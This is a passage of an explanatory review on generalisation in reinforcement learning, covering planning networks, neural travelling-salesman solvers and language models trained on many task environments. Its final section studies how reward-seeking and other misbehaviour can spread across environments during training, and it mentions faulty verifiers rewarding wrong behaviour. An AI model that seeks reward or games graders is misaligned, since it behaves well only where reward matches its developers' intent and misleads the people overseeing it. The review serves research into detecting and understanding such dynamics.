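The failures in Logistics come from the network's design. Message passing can compute only properties expressible in $C_2$, a logic with counting quantifiers but only two variables per formula. It therefore cannot compute some relations that link three objects, such as whether the vehicle carrying a parcel is in the parcel's destination city. When Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner added this information to the state, the share of Logistics problems solved rose from 36% to 91%.

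The network can also compute this itself if it stores numbers for pairs of objects and lets pairs that share an object exchange messages. In the 2024 study, this change raised the number of large Logistics problems solved from 10 to all 20. In Gripper, however, the share of problems solved fell from 100% to 61%, probably because the extra messages made training too slow to finish. The networks in that study learned from exact distances to the goal, not by trial and error.

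Changing how a problem is described can have the same effect as changing the network. An ordinary graph network can learn to find a way through a grid with obstacles if each cell is an object. If the objects are instead the row and column numbers, the network cannot pass messages directly between neighbouring cells and can compute only distances that ignore the obstacles. With this description it solved 60% of test grids, while a network that represents pairs of objects solved all of them. The test grids were hardly larger than the training grids, so size did not cause the failures.

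The number of rounds is another limit. In the Reward problem, the agent could not find its way to the nearest item when that item was more than 30 steps away, because 30 rounds cannot measure a longer path.

### Rules the training data do not reveal

A network may fail to learn a general rule that it can express. In Spanner, the agent walks down a corridor and cannot go back for a spanner it has missed. Ordinary graph networks can recognise such dead ends, but the learned policies failed on instances with more spanners or nuts than in training. When Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner replaced the learned values with exact ones from a table, the policy solved every test problem. They concluded that training had sampled too few dead ends.

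In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in supervised learning. They trained graph networks to predict Q-values from optimal plans for small problems. The predictions were accurate for the actions in those plans, but the networks gave nearly the same value to every other action, so the policies chose almost at random. In Blocksworld, such a policy reached only five blocks before its success rate fell below 30%. When they added a penalty that pushed the other actions' estimates above the best action's, the same network trained on the same plans reached 55 blocks.

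Results on Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles and can trap themselves, show how much the training signal matters. Aichmüller and colleagues' agent solved none of the 90 problems, which they attribute to a lack of useful feedback from failed attempts. Müller and colleagues' best policy, trained on optimal plans, solved 38% of test problems from the same competition, so graph networks can represent policies that solve at least some of these problems.

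### The travelling-salesman problem

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Researchers measure a tour's gap, the percentage by which it is longer than the best known tour. Many learned policies use attention to build the tour one city at a time, so they can run on a map of any size that fits in memory. However, their tours get worse as the maps grow. In *Purity Law for Generalizable Neural TSP Solvers* (2025), an attention model trained on 100-city maps had a gap of 5% on maps of up to 100 cities, 14% on maps of 101 to 1,000, and 43% on maps of 1,001 to 5,000.

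Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems*, tested two well-known models on still larger maps. POMO learned by reinforcement learning and LEHD from good solutions, both on maps of 100 cities. These are their gaps:

| Method | 1,000 cities | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting cities in random order | 12.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 14.2% |
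| POMO | 40.6% | 72.1% | out of memory | out of memory |
| LEHD, nearest 100 cities | 4.5% | 12.8% | 17.4% | 121.4% |
| LEHD, nearest 100 cities, rescaled | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

At 1,000 cities, POMO was already much worse than a simple method that takes less than a second. LEHD considered only the 100 cities nearest to its current position, yet it still failed on the largest maps. Rescaling each group of 100 cities to look like a training map almost eliminated the drop in performance, without changing the network's weights. Most of LEHD's drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs, not from the lack of a rule that works on larger maps.

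Irazusta Garmendia (2026), in *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer*, explains where such unfamiliar inputs come from. If $n$ cities lie scattered over a unit square, the links in a good tour have lengths of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so at 1,000 cities they are only a third as long as at 100. This also affects policies that improve an existing tour. A standard improvement removes the links from $a$ to $b$ and from $c$ to $d$, then reconnects the tour the other way, which changes its length by

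$$\Delta = d_{ac} + d_{bd} - d_{ab} - d_{cd}$$

Earlier policies had to learn to estimate $\Delta$. With 500 or more cities, the three that Irazusta Garmendia tested did worse than always making the best available swap. The new policy, NICO, receives $\Delta$ exactly and learns only a correction to it, from inputs such as angles and ratios of lengths that don't depend on the map's scale. It was trained on at most 100 cities, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. At 1,000 cities its gap was 1.1%, compared with 10.7% for always making the best swap and 36% for the best earlier policy of this kind. The scale-free inputs helped only when the policy also received $\Delta$, because $\Delta$ can't be computed from ratios and angles alone.

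LEHD has a smaller gap than NICO at 1,000 cities. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it reached 0.7% by rebuilding parts of its tour 1,000 times, but its gap was still 12.5% at 10,000 cities.

The best results of 2026 also use some training on large maps. In *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers*, Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on optimal tours of small maps, then used reinforcement learning on large ones, with tour length as the only reward. When the model went from 100 to 500 cities, the gap was 0.33%, compared with 2.71% without the second stage and 2.29% without the first. Training on small maps therefore helped but did not replace training on large ones. When the model went from 1,000 to 10,000 cities, the gap was 2.05%. LKH-3, a leading conventional solver, reached 0.09% on those maps but took 5.6 minutes for the test set, compared with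 34 seconds for the model.

### Searching at test time

An agent that cannot rely on a learned rule can search for a solution to each new instance. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can get them permanently stuck. Aichmüller and colleagues' agent solved 13 of 90 Sokoban problems, while the classical planner LAMA solved 44. Two other methods, which use learned estimates to guide a full search, solved 32 and 38.

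These planners know the exact rules of the problem, whereas Skipper, an agent from *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, plans with a learned model. One part of the agent proposes a few states as checkpoints, and another estimates how well the agent could get from each checkpoint to the others. The agent plans a route through this small graph and heads for the next checkpoint, attending only to the parts of the grid relevant to that stretch. This can help in a hard layout if each short stretch resembles something from training, even though the whole route does not.

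The thesis reports that Skipper, trained on only 50 grid layouts, coped well with layouts that differed from them, including harder ones. It also reports that the model in such planners can propose checkpoints that are impossible to reach, and that most agents pursue them anyway. Training a separate evaluator to reject these checkpoints improved several kinds of planning agent.

A learned search that works on shallow trees may fail on deeper ones. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to imitate known search algorithms on trees with rewards at a few endpoints. At each step, the model receives a rough estimate of the value of the node it has just visited and chooses where to go next. The models showed some ability to handle deeper trees and longer searches than in training, though Kim and colleagues describe this only as a possibility. They also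 proved that a transformer can carry out these algorithms exactly, but the network in the proof gets wider as the number of search steps grows, so the proof doesn't provide one network that works at every depth.

### When there is a rule to find

Blocksworld and the travelling-salesman problem are more alike than these results suggest, because finding the shortest solution is NP-hard in both. No known algorithm always finds it in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But a Blocksworld test accepts any plan that reaches the goal, and the stacking rule always produces one. In the travelling-salesman problem, every order of the cities is a valid tour, so tours are judged only by length.

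The networks in these experiments make each choice in polynomial time, so a policy that always found the shortest tour would solve the travelling salesman problem in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The networks can probably learn only approximate rules, and how well these work on larger problems depends on how the cities are arranged. Evenly scattered cities look much the same locally at any size after rescaling, which probably explains why LEHD's gap stayed near 3% up to 100,000 cities. Real maps are less regular, and Davidovitch and colleagues' model had a gap of 5.4% on those with about 12,000 to 14,000 cities, compared with 2.05% on random maps of 10,000.

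Whether a general rule exists can therefore depend on the choice of reward. Finding the shortest plan in Logistics is NP-hard too, but finding any plan that delivers every parcel is easy. After adding the missing information about cities, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner changed the training objective from minimising the number of steps to maximising the chance of reaching the goal without looping. The share of test problems the policy solved rose from 91% to 100%.

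## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on sets of tasks

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights, so they learned everything about walls, coins or blocks from their training instances. A language model begins reinforcement learning after it has been trained to predict text in a huge collection of documents, and often after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked examples. It can already solve many of the test problems before reinforcement learning starts. A good score on new problems therefore shows little about what reinforcement learning contributed unless it is compared with the same model's score beforehand.

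### Prompts as instances

In the simplest setting, an instance is a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, together with a program called a verifier that checks the answer. The state is the text so far, the action is what the model writes next, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In other settings, an instance is a task inside software, such as buying a particular item in a simulated online shop, and the model alternates between writing commands and reading the results.

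A test can differ from this training in several ways. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" for three practices: collecting more attempts in a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under fixed rules, and building new worlds with different rules. A new algebra problem from a familiar collection is a new instance of a known task, like a new level of a known game. An online shop is a new kind of task for a model trained only in a simulated household.

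Many of these studies train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that has no value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

In GRPO, if one of eight answers to a prompt is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.38. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The useful prompts are therefore those the model solves only some of the time, which the learnability score $p(1-p)$ also favours. GRPO doesn't predict returns, so it avoids the pressure that value prediction put on Procgen networks to tell instances apart.

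### Training on the test problems

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested directly whether such training makes a model memorise. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then scored both copies on the test problems. A model that memorises answers should do far better when it has been trained on the test problems. Unlike the generalisation gap, this test compares two policies on the same set of instances.

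The table shows the percentage of test problems solved by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, GSM8K contains school word problems, DeepScaler is another collection of mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains healthcare exam questions.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on 10% of the training problems | Trained on all training problems | Trained on the test problems |
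|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 73.64 | 74.04 | 74.00 |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 88.76 | 91.72 | 91.87 |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.05 | 42.36 | 42.64 |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 72.94 | 75.20 | 75.60 |

Training on the test problems themselves brought no clear advantage on any benchmark. Chen and colleagues found similarly small differences with a three-billion-parameter model, another training algorithm, a model from a different family and three sets of reasoning questions outside mathematics. (The large gain on HeadQA is doubtful. At both model sizes, the score before training is identical to the one printed for a model fine-tuned on the test set, which suggests a copying error.)

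The model trained by reinforcement learning on the MATH test problems still failed a quarter of them, whereas the maze networks of 2018 could memorise 1,000 levels with random rewards. This is probably because the reward depends only on whether the model's answer was right, so a model that never solves a problem never learns its answer. Supervised fine-tuning does show the model the answers, and with it, training on the test problems made a large difference. A model fine-tuned on them scored 64.2 on MATH, compared with 42.0 for one fine-tuned on worked solutions to the training problems.

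Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen test problems are no longer enough to measure generalisation in these models. A more favourable reading of the result is that the models generalise almost perfectly to new problems from the same source. Chen and colleagues also argue that the original model had not already seen the test problems, because training improved its score. The improvement doesn't rule this out, because a model that had seen problems from both the training and test sets could still improve with practice.

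The number of training problems mattered less than the number of levels usually does in games. Training on a tenth of the problems produced 92% of the gain from the full set on MATH and 95% on DeepScaler, but only 11% on GSM8K.

### One training problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single mathematics problem. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one, and this approach outperformed training on larger datasets across various reasoning benchmarks. Because the method includes selecting the problem, a random one may not work as well.

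An agent that starts from random weights could not improve at chemistry by training on one mathematics problem, because the problem contains almost no chemistry. The language model must already have contained the chemistry knowledge, and the training must have made the model use it more reliably. Some researchers object more generally that reinforcement learning elicits knowledge already in the base model (the model before this training) and adds little.

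A common way to examine the objection is to give the base model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a base model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.05$ on each independent attempt, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Suppose training then raises the success rate on a single attempt to 90%. The trained model is much more useful, but the base model could already find the solution. Success on problems that the base model fails even with a very large number of attempts would be stronger evidence of a new ability.

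In long tasks, it is hard to separate eliciting existing abilities from teaching new ones. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) studies models that use a computer's command line. It concludes that earlier training supplies the basic skills, while reinforcement learning mainly shapes the higher-level decisions about which skills to use and how to combine them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the contribution similarly in its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". A few decisions can matter a great deal, even when the model could already make each of them correctly some of the time. If a task needs ten decisions and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises each to 95%, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

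The single-problem results show that elicitation can produce a large gain, but not that it explains every gain from larger training sets. To the extent that it does, generalisation to new problems depends mostly on the base model's earlier training, and the reinforcement-learning instances bring out abilities the model already had.

### The same task under a different rule

Changing a task's rules between training and testing moves the test further from the training instances. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) did this with two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task based on real city streets, the model followed instructions such as "turn right at the next intersection". Its actions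 were compass directions during training and relative directions, such as "left" and "slightly right", in the test. The prompt always included the current rule.

Chu and colleagues took copies of the same 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning, and gave them either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with PPO, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows success rates for the card game and the share of correct steps for navigation, both under the new rule.

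| Task | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

In other tests, the rule stayed fixed and what the model saw changed. Reinforcement learning on black cards raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while fine-tuning on black cards lowered it to 13.7%. Reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised the score on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%. When the cards were shown as images, the reward included a penalty for misreading them, and reinforcement learning also made the model better at recognising them.

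It is not obvious why reinforcement learning should help with a new rule. A king is worth 10 throughout training, so a model that reads the rule in the prompt earns the same reward as one that always uses 10. Ordinary CoinRun levels have the same problem, because they don't distinguish getting the coin from running to the end. The base model's existing tendency to follow instructions probably determines which of the two the trained model does, provided that training leaves that tendency intact. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, conclude from earlier studies that reinforcement learning tends to preserve a model's pretrained representations better than fine-tuning does.

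Two failures that Chu and colleagues report fit this account. When they applied reinforcement learning to a model that had been fine-tuned too much, it kept applying the training rule and did not recover. A model trained without any fine-tuning also failed to improve, because its output was rambling and contained no usable answer to reward. Other base models can follow instructions well enough not to need fine-tuning first.

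The contrast in the paper's title is too sharp to be a general law. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed about 85% of card hands under the new rule. The results of fine-tuning also depend on the examples used. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their seven-billion-parameter model on MATH training problems. It scored 23.6 on the test problems when trained on bare questions and answers, and 42.0 when trained on worked solutions. Both scores are far below the 68.8 it achieved before fine-tuning, so neither version shows fine-tuning at its best.

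Reinforcement learning also helped more when the model could use feedback to revise its answers during a test problem. In Chu and colleagues' set-up, a verifier commented on each answer. With the same amount of computation, reinforcement learning improved the score under the new card rule by 0.5 points when the model had one attempt and by 6 points when it had ten. Some of the benefit may come from learning to correct mistakes, as in the guessing game with clothing pictures.

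Chen and colleagues made a harsher test by rewriting MATH problems around false premises. One premise was that addition comes before multiplication, so $2 + 3 \times 4$ equals 20. Their trained seven-billion-parameter model solved 74.8% of the ordinary problems and 41.2% of the altered ones, and the smaller model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In the example they describe, the model used the standard order of operations instead of the new one. Human reviewers judged about 95% of a sample of the altered problems solvable. But the main comparison doesn't include the model's score before training, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning reduced or increased this weakness.

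### Harder and less familiar problems

Averages over a test set can also hide failures on its harder problems. Chen and colleagues divided MATH into five difficulty levels and trained a separate model on each. The five models had nearly the same average score across all levels, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, while those trained on hard problems did well on easy ones. The gap between the model trained at a given level and the others grew with difficulty.

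Xi and colleagues found much better transfer from easy to hard in software environments. They used five: WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the model answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, based on making items in Minecraft; ALFWorld, a simulated household; and BabyAI, a grid world. They called a task easy or hard according to how often a seven-billion-parameter model solved it before training. These are that model's average scores on the hard test tasks:

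| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

The two results probably differ because the tasks are hard for different reasons. Easy and hard shopping tasks use the same pages and commands, so a model that has learned to operate the shop knows most of what both require. A hard competition problem, however, may need a mathematical idea that no easy problem uses. Training on easy tasks before hard ones often gave the best results, including a score of 64.0 on the hard TextCraft tasks.

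Similarity of subject matter also affects generalisation. Chen and colleagues pooled 44,785 problems from their benchmarks, represented each as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and trained on 2,000 problems whose lists were close together. They measured how much the training changed the score on five sets of 80 problems, ranging from the most to the least similar to the training problems.

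| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The benefit shrinks steadily with distance in both models. Chen and colleagues also infer that narrow training harms performance on distant problems, but the evidence is weak, since a loss of 2.5 points on a set of 80 problems equals two problems.

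### More environments

If training on a narrow set of problems helps mainly with similar ones, a natural response is to train on many kinds. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 programs that generate problems in areas such as algebra, logic, graph theory and games, along with verifiers for the answers. As in Procgen, each program can produce practically unlimited instances, and the experimenter can also adjust their difficulty. This removes the shortage of instances within each task, but the training set still covers only about a hundred kinds of task.

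*RLVE* (2025) expands the collection to 400 environments, each of which moves to harder problems once the model does well on the current ones. Training on more of these environments consistently improved performance on environments the model had not been trained on. Joint training on all 400 also improved results on benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logical reasoning.

Adding environments usually adds training problems too, so a better score may come from either. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) separates the two by using a total of 20,000 problems for each model. One model was trained on a single kind of coding task and another on four kinds. The second did better on mathematics tests, which neither was trained for. This is clearer evidence that variety itself helps, although it comes from one base model and only two training mixtures.

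*EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments. Scores on unseen tool-use tasks rose each time, but by less the second time. *EnvFactory* interprets this as diminishing returns and suggests that the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller increase would be expected even if every environment were equally useful.

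The quality of the environments can matter more than their number. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* argues that coverage of many task categories does not by itself explain generalisation. Its method, RIVER, discards poor environments and improves the verifiers. Models trained with RIVER on fewer than 30% of the environments in an existing collection generalised better than models trained on the full collection, and this held across several models and algorithms. A faulty verifier rewards wrong behaviour, and adding more environments with faulty verifiers would reinforce that behaviour.

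### Whole environments left out of training

Xi and colleagues measured transfer to new kinds of task by training a model in one of their five environments and testing it in the other four. Each environment has its own commands and its own way of describing the situation. The table shows how many points the model's score changed after training.

| Training environment | Same environment, 3B model | Other four, 3B model | Same environment, 7B model | Other four, 7B model |
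|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The larger model gained an average of 41 points on unseen tasks in its training environment and 3.4 points in the other environments. Most of what it learned was therefore specific to the training environment. A conventional split between training and test tasks would have measured only the gain in that environment.

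The averages combine gains and losses. After training in SearchQA, the larger model's score rose from 28.6 to 47.1 in WebShop but fell from 26.6 to 16.8 in ALFWorld. After training in BabyAI, its WebShop score fell to 10.3. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step, and a model that had come to rely on that list would do badly in WebShop. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so reliance on the list cannot be the whole explanation. Xi and colleagues find that transfer depends on how much background knowledge, observations and commands change between environments.

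They also trained models in several environments, either one after another or mixed together. Models trained in sequence did well in each new environment and lost little performance in the earlier ones, while mixed training gave the best overall balance. This is a practical solution when someone knows where a model will be used. However, it makes the later environments part of the training set, so the results are weaker evidence about performance in unseen environments.

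### Traits that spread across environments

Training in one environment may give a model habits that it carries into others, such as checking its work more often or thinking more about how a grader will judge its answer. Scores don't show which habits carry over. Several studies from late 2026 use equations from evolutionary biology to predict which habits, or traits, become more common.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation. For a fixed prompt, let $z$ be 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w$ be the factor by which a training update multiplies that response's probability. The change in the trait's frequency $T$ is then

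$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

where the covariance is an average over the model's responses before the update. Suppose 20% of responses show the trait and the update makes them 1.1 times as likely on average. The trait's frequency rises to 22%, whether or not the reward has anything to do with the trait. In simulations with a tabular policy and a reward that depended only on the quality of an action, traits that happened to accompany high quality became more common and those that accompanied low quality became rarer.

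A second tool, the replicator equation, describes how fast this happens. In its simplest form, each batch of training changes the log-odds of a trait, $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by an amount proportional to its advantage in reward, $g$:

$$\Delta L = c\,g$$

If $c\,g = 0.1$, a trait that appears in 1% of responses reaches 50% after 46 batches, and one that appears in 0.01% reaches 50% after 92. A trait can therefore be very rare before training and common afterwards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested an equation of this type on 318 training runs, after fitting its learning constant to one of them. The predicted gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, and were better than predictions based only on what the starting model could achieve in several attempts. Using measurements from before training, the equation also predicted whether a particular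 misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions.

With many environments, a trait can also grow because practice in one strengthens it in others. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explores this with a toy model of reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about how to obtain reward and acting on the result. The expected reward in an environment is

$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

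where $p$ is the probability that the model reasons in this way, $a$ is its average reward when it does, and $b$ is its average reward when it doesn't. The post calls $b$ the local skill, because it comes from habits suited to that one environment. Reward-seeking gains ground as long as $a$ is greater than $b$.

Suppose training lasts 1,000 batches. In a single environment, every batch improves the local skill, meaning the one specific to that environment, which may soon catch up with reward-seeking and end reward-seeking's advantage. If the batches are split evenly across 100 environments and local skills don't transfer, each local skill gets only ten batches of practice, while a habit that transfers perfectly still benefits from all 1,000. Variety therefore slows the learning of local skills but not of the general habit.

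Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops trait selection decomposition, a more general framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several models and training set-ups.

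The toy model in *Physics of RL* makes a related prediction, that if training runs to convergence, reward-seeking dominates above a critical number of environments. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. The result assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage on average, that it transfers at least as well as local skills do, and that the two don't affect each other. The post calls some of these assumptions unrealistic and advises against taking the details too seriously.

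Readers of the post also pointed out that arithmetic works in many environments but has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same pressure should favour careful reading, checking one's work and other useful general skills, which is why developers train on varied tasks. Variety therefore selects for whatever transfers and earns reward, and researchers may not be able to tell from the training scores which of these habits a model has acquired. A reward-seeking model might behave well wherever the reward matches what its developers want, and badly elsewhere. To find out when models learn to seek reward rather than acquire other habits, *Physics of RL* proposes experiments on small language models in which researchers can measure, and perhaps set, how much reward each habit earns, how quickly it improves and how well it transfers.
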